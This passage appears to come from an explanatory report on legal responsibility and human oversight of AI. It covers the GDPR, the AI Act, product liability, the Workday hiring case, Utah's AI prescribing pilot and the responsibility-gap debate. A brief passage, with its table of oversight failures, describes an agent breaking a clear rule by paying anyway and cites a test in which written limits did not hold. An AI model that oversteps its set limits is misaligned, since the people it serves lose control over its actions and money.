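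The factory's fraud score probably falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR in most cases, because the regulation protects people and most suppliers are companies. A self-employed electrician who depends on prompt payment might have a claim if the factory held his invoices based only on his score.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision. The EU's AI Act also sets rules about the person who oversees the system, but mainly for uses it classes as high-risk. These include hiring, scoring people's creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, and serving as a safety component in certain products. The Act leaves fraud detection out of its credit-scoring category, so the factory's invoice model is probably not high-risk, but a model that ranked the factory's job applicants generally would be.

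The Act requires the developer, which it calls the provider, to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples here are for a hiring model.

| The overseer must be able to | For example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it | Know that the developer tested it only on applications for office jobs |
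| Stay aware of automation bias | Notice that she has agreed with the last 200 rankings |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 70 is not a 70% chance of doing well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone whom the model ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the ranking without losing any applications |

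For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must appoint overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, suspend use if the system may present a serious enough risk, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it is using the system.

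These articles require the employer to equip the overseer. They give her no separate duty to catch errors, and the Act's fines for breaking these rules, up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, apply to companies. This gives her some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone. An employer who gives one clerk 300 requests a day would struggle to argue that she had the necessary support, though the Act doesn't specify how much time an overseer needs.

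Articles 14 and 26 don't set a minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. An employer could appoint a trained person with full authority and a working stop button who still misses most of the mistakes, as many participants did in the supervision experiments. Testing the overseer with planted errors would reveal this, but neither article explicitly requires it. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying both articles and could recommend such a test in them.

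No company has to comply with either article yet. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the wording of the two articles unchanged.

The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling copies of the unchanged design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring model launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for as long as private employers use it unchanged. Developers update agents much more often,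 but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant design change.

The same amendments weakened a duty that covers nearly all AI systems. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level.

### Compensation for defective software

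The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes software developers liable for harm caused by defects in their products, even if they took reasonable care. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must have the directive in national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

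If an app recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and injures a patient, she has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court can also presume that the app was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if she shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In the Horizon cases, English courts instead presumed that the computer worked.

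The directive also limits how far a developer can use human oversight as a defence. Even if a doctor should have noticed the wrong dose, the developer still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the doctor or the hospital. A court can reduce the amount if the patient herself was at fault. A developer also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates after sale.

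Under the directive, people can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. The factory could not use it to recover the 4,000 euros that its agent paid to a fraudster, and a rejected job applicant could not use it to claim for discrimination. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Courts therefore still decide most of these cases under national contract and negligence law.

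### A software supplier as the employer's agent

The best-known US case about responsibility for automated decisions concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied without success for more than 100 jobs through websites that ran on Workday's software. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability, although Workday was not the employer for any of the jobs.

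US discrimination laws cover employers and their agents, meaning people or companies that act on an employer's behalf. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers controlled the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue. As Mobley described it, the software recommended some applicants and rejected others rather than just applying employers' criteria mechanically. If so, employers had handed Workday part of a traditional hiring task. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it didn't find workers for employers.

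On this reasoning, a company that sells a spreadsheet is not the employer's agent when the employer uses it to sort applicants by its own rule, but a supplier whose model identifies which applicants look promising may be one. This distinction roughly matches the one between traditional software and predictive models, but it depends on the task the employer delegates, not on the technology.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The 2024 ruling addressed only whether Workday could be liable if Mobley's allegations were true, and Workday can challenge the 2025 approval once both sides have gathered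 evidence.

The age claim is based on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group whether or not anyone intended it. This theory suits cases about predictive models because plaintiffs don't have to prove intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but private lawsuits can continue.

Both Workday and SCHUFA argued that their customers made the decisions. Under the SCHUFA ruling, whether this argument succeeds depends on how strongly the customer relies on the score, which the company producing it may not know. Under the Workday ruling, it depends on the task the customer has handed over, which a supplier can usually find in its own product description. Neither ruling releases a bank or employer from liability for its own discriminatory decisions.

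### Prescribing under gradually reduced review

Laws usually set one level of oversight for a system, but Utah has set one that falls as the system gains experience. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI assesses photographs of a patient's face and prescribes creams or gels for acne. The AI can choose from eight medicines and may not prescribe pills. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages.

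| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Review prescriptions each week, after the AI has sent them |
| All later patients | Check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month |

Two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, which cites the company's agreement with the state. The pilot then replaces approval with an audit of every prescription, and later with an audit of a sample.

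Even if physicians found no serious error among the first 500 patients, the true rate could still be about 1 in 170. Suppose the rate is 1 in 500 and the AI later writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, two of them seriously wrong. A random check of 10% would miss both in about 81% of months. Over a year, the checks would have a 92% chance of including at least one of the 24 wrong prescriptions, but about 22 of them would go unreviewed. That may be acceptable for an acne cream but would not be for a heart medicine.

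The state will also receive data on the pilot. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must notify the state of harmful reactions within 24 hours and report how often the physicians agree with the AI. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that Nolla sends the state monthly figures on patients and any outcomes it has observed. The agreement rate is hard to interpret if physicians see the AI's choice first, because automation bias would raise it. It would be more informative if physicians chose a treatment from the photographs before seeing the AI's choice.

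Utah permits this by agreeing not to enforce certain rules against one company for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can grant this only together with the agency that regulates the field. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that such pilots raise questions about clinical accountability.

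Utah's web page on the pilots, quoted by The Western Journal, states that companies remain responsible for their actions and that the state does not vouch for their products. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that, under the state's AI law, the pilot agreements can include restitution to users and civil fines. A state promise not to enforce licensing rules does not by itself stop a patient from suing.

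The physicians' position is less clear. Nolla's chief executive has said that each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, although no person writes it. Physicians approve the treatment for the first 100 patients. From the 501st patient on, the named clinician may never have seen the case, but a patient or a newspaper could still take the name to mean that she had. This could create a moral crumple zone, in which she is blamed for errors she had little power to prevent. Whether a court would hold her responsible probably depends on what she agreed to supervise and whether she had a real chance to do it.

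Doctors had objected to an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in staged pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Utah kept the Doctronic pilot but dropped two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before its own pilot was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two other companies with new pilots need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This is a stronger safeguard than a patient count alone because someone has to look at the results first.

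### The responsibility gap

Utah can assign responsibility to a company by agreement, but some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves it when a learning system causes harm. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour to predict it, and can control it.
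2. A machine that goes on learning while in use can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So neither is responsible for what it then does.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.

In that case, nobody can justly be held responsible for the harm. Matthias did not think society would give up such machines, so he expected this responsibility gap to grow.

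His argument does not apply to the factory's matching rule, which is fully predictable. It also does not explain Horizon or Robodebt, where people knew about the problems or could have found out. It fits agents better, because nobody at the factory could have predicted that the agent would treat one particular email from a fraudster as genuine.

The first step is the weakest, because people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the individual case. A dog owner doesn't know whom her dog will bite, but she knows that dogs sometimes bite and can keep hers on a lead. The finance manager knows that fraudsters send false account details and that agents make mistakes, so she can require a phone call before the first payment to any new account. If responsibility requires foreseeing only the kind of harm, much of the gap closes. Some of it may remain where a system does something no reasonable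 person would have thought to guard against.

Even then, the law can compensate victims, as the Product Liability Directive does by not requiring fault. A developer that took every known precaution may therefore have to pay an injured patient despite having done nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks every serious harm needs someone to blame will still see a gap. People accept that nobody is at fault when lightning kills, but the comparison is imperfect because a developer chooses to sell its product.

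### Meaningful human control

Another reply is to design systems that prevent the gap. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI agents.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The factory could test this by giving its agent two invoices that are identical except that one lists a new bank account. The manager considers a new account a reason for caution, so an agent that treats both invoices alike is not tracking her reasons.

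Some reasons are close to the action, such as paying this invoice by the 30th, while others are more distant, such as sending money only to real suppliers. An agent can respond perfectly to the first kind and fail to respond to the second, for example by paying a fraudster on time and within its limit.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. A clerk who approves payments after four seconds, without knowing how the agent checks an account, doesn't meet this condition, even though her name is in the log. The manager who set the agent's permissions might meet it without approving any payments. A system can therefore have a human in the loop without being under meaningful control, and the reverse is also possible.

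Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing only overall patterns is too coarse to prevent some harms. They conclude that people should also oversee the agent before it starts, by setting its rules, limits and values and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a person. Afterwards, people should inspect what happened and revise these instructions. Baum and colleagues consider this approach arguably compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act.

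In their account, the person who sets the instructions is answerable for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Being answerable means that others can demand an explanation from her, which is less than being to blame. They also distinguish four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail. In the factory, these might be:

| Failure | Example |
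|---|---|
| Specification | The manager never mentioned new bank accounts |
| Translation | She wrote "confirm new accounts", and the software turned this into "email the supplier" |
| Compliance | The agent had a clear rule against paying and paid anyway |
| Inspection | The log showed earlier payments to unconfirmed accounts, but nobody read it |

Asking whether a failure was one of specification or compliance is more useful than asking whether a human was in control, because each points to a different person or company. The manager would have the most to explain about the specification, and the developer about compliance.

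It also has a weakness, because written limits may not hold, as the replayed Claude test showed. A manager who relies on them may have only an illusion of control, a danger that Baum and colleagues also discuss. A fixed block in ordinary software is safer for the few actions that would do the most harm. Being answerable regardless of fault is also somewhat unfair. Two managers might give their agents the same careful instructions, but if a fraudster impersonated one manager's supplier, only that manager would have to explain a loss.

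### Holding the organisation responsible

Some writers think existing ideas cover these cases. Employers have long been liable for mistakes their employees make at work, even when no manager could have predicted them. An organisation chooses its staff and tools, profits from them, and can train, monitor and insure. The same applies to software. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people decide to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is.

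The analogy with employees works well for compensation but is incomplete. An employer is usually liable because the employee did something wrong, such as acting carelessly, and it is unclear what carelessness means for a program. Courts can avoid this problem by asking whether the organisation was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the system, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. Or they can ask whether the system's action would have been careless if a person had done it, which is easier for victims because they don't have to find out what went on inside the company. Either approach would extend existing law without a new theory of machine responsibility.

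Holding the organisation responsible does not show which people inside it should have acted differently. To prevent the next failure, the organisation still needs to trace its own decisions, much as Baum and colleagues propose.

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, doubt that such tracing will always be possible. An agent's steps vary from run to run and respond to the user's earlier messages, while the user responds to the agent, so their contributions become hard to separate. They conclude that law may have to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent. Their conclusion is most convincing for creative work, where copyright can depend on who wrote what. A victim's claim for compensation often doesn't require separating the contributions. Under the Product Liability Directive, for example, several companies liable for the same damage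 each owe the victim the full amount, and can dispute their shares among themselves afterwards.

### A score, a draft and a payment

Suppose the factory uses a model to score job applicants, and the hiring manager interviews only those who score above 60. The rest have in effect been rejected by an automated decision, so Article 22 probably applies, and under SCHUFA it may also apply to the supplier that produced the score. In the United States, the supplier could also be liable as the factory's agent. The factory chose the threshold and the supplier chose the training data, so each has a choice to explain. There would be a responsibility gap only if they could not find out why the model scored one group lower, and then it would be reasonable to ask why they used it for hiring.

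When a model writes a draft, it is easier to identify a responsible person. If the manager asks a language model for a rejection letter, reads it and signs it, she has had a chance to correct it, and the factory answers for what it sends. That argument is weaker if the model also recommended the rejection and she signs nearly everything it writes. The Court of Justice has not ruled on such a case, but under the reasoning in SCHUFA, calling the text a draft should not matter, because a written recommendation can determine the outcome as much as a number can.

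When the agent pays a fraudster, the factory will usually still owe the real supplier the 4,000 euros. Whether it can recover the loss from the agent's developer depends mostly on its contract with the developer. Its claim is weak if the manager had set no rule for new accounts, and stronger if she had set one that the agent ignored. The factory is unlikely to recover much from the clerk if she made only an ordinary mistake, since German courts, for example, limit what employers can claim from staff in such cases.

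The factory needs the agent's log to prove which of these happened. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs probably doesn't apply to an agent that pays invoices, so the factory has to decide how long to keep the log. Even for the hiring model, six months may be too short, because a rejected applicant could bring a claim after the factory has deleted the record of her score.
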